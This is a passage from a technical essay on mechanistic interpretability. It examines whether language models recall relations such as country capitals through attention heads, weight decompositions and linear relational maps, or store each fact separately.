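Removing the capital heads left accuracy on other relations almost unchanged (0.89 before and 0.90 after), so they are not heads that every task needs. But the test could remove up to 150 heads at once. Like any removal test, it shows that the heads are necessary but doesn't show that they carry out the mapping.

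Many heads implement a relation such as "capital of" to different degrees, and one head often implements several relations. Elhelo and Geva found 25 heads in GPT-2 Small and 46 in GPT-2 Medium that copy names, map countries to capitals, or do something similar, and that earlier circuit studies had not identified. Between 20% and 36% of the heads they classified suppress the answers to some relation. An operator for capitals would therefore be a sum over heads. Bushnaq and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by decomposing the weights. Most of the query and key pieces in the attention layer they studied span several heads, and a pair of pieces responsible for attending to recent tokens acts in several heads at once. If value and output pieces for capitals are spread out in the same way, scoring heads separately could miss a map that appears only in their sum.

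A head can hold a sizeable operator, since W_VO in Llama 3.1 8B can have a rank of up to 128, more than the 68 directions in Hernandez and colleagues' edits. But a head can pass the 15% threshold with a few memorised pairs. Elhelo and Geva calculated the scores from single-token names, but in 53 of 64 combinations of model and relation, the scores predicted the heads' behaviour about as well or better for entities whose names take several tokens. The method works less well in early layers, where activations may not yet be in a form that the output vocabulary can describe, and it doesn't examine what determines where a head attends.

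Elhelo and Geva suggest that such heads implement some of the relations for which Hernandez and colleagues found linear maps, but they did not compare W_VO with an LRE. The parameter decomposition studies did not compare their pieces with an LRE either, so it is unknown whether the pieces a model needs to recall capitals add up to anything like W_r.

### Cost, tuning and grouping

Bushnaq and colleagues fully decomposed a model about a hundredth the size of GPT-J. Using a narrower dataset takes less computation. Vigouroux and Sharkey extracted what the same model uses for CSS, a language for styling web pages, with about 7% of the computation that the full decomposition took. They needed 1,638 pieces rather than 9,972.

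Tuning is harder to fix. Bushnaq and colleagues balance five loss terms and say they aren't confident that their choices are the best. *Weights Read and Write Features* reports that the sparsity penalty was often too weak or too strong, which left pieces active almost everywhere or almost nowhere. The near-chance scores on Gemma and Qwen may partly reflect this, since a team rarely tunes a rival method as well as its own. The masks don't catch every error either. Masking supposedly unimportant pieces moved the model's predictions by a divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps of gradient ascent and 40.2 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that some failures of this kind are harmless because nobody would ever remove those combinations of pieces, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

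Finding a relation operator also requires grouping the pieces of the decomposition. A rank-20 operator can be written as a sum of 20 rank-one pieces in many ways, and only the sum is meaningful. This may be one reason two full decompositions of the same model matched poorly, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 between the best-matching directions. To build operators from the pieces, Bushnaq and colleagues group those that are important at the same token. But in "The capital of France is", the pieces that process "capital" and "France" may be important at different tokens, in which case this grouping would separate them.

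Redundancy creates the opposite problem, in which the decomposition can miss pieces altogether. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy network to copy a number in two attention layers, either of which could do the task alone, and the decomposition missed many of the pieces involved. The penalty on importance is lower when the decomposition keeps one copy and discards the other. When many heads help recall capitals, a decomposition could find enough of them to produce "Paris" and leave out the rest. Editing the pieces it found might then fail because the omitted heads still promote the old answer.

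### When the model stores facts one by one

A perfect decomposition could still find no operator. Suppose that a layer stores each capital separately, by adding up one piece per country:

W = Σ_i o_i s_iᵀ

Here o_i is the vector for the capital of country i. If the countries' vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, W s_France is exactly the vector for Paris. The same holds for every other stored country, with no rule connecting one pair to the next.

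This layer would nevertheless have an excellent LRE. Its Jacobian is W at every input, so averaging it over eight countries gives W, which also contains the entries for all the other countries. The LRE would then give the right capitals for those countries too, although the model had memorised each one. Hernandez and colleagues' score of 0.88 on new countries therefore doesn't rule out a table, because their matrix comes from model weights that already encoded the answers.

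Parameter decomposition could distinguish a shared map from a table of separate facts, which an LRE cannot do. If the countries' vectors overlap heavily and the same pieces are important for all of them, the model has a shared map. If each country has its own piece, as the two Python libraries seem to, the model itself contains the table. "Capital of" would then exist in the weights only as the pieces that all these prompts share, which would handle the request for a capital but would not map France to Paris.
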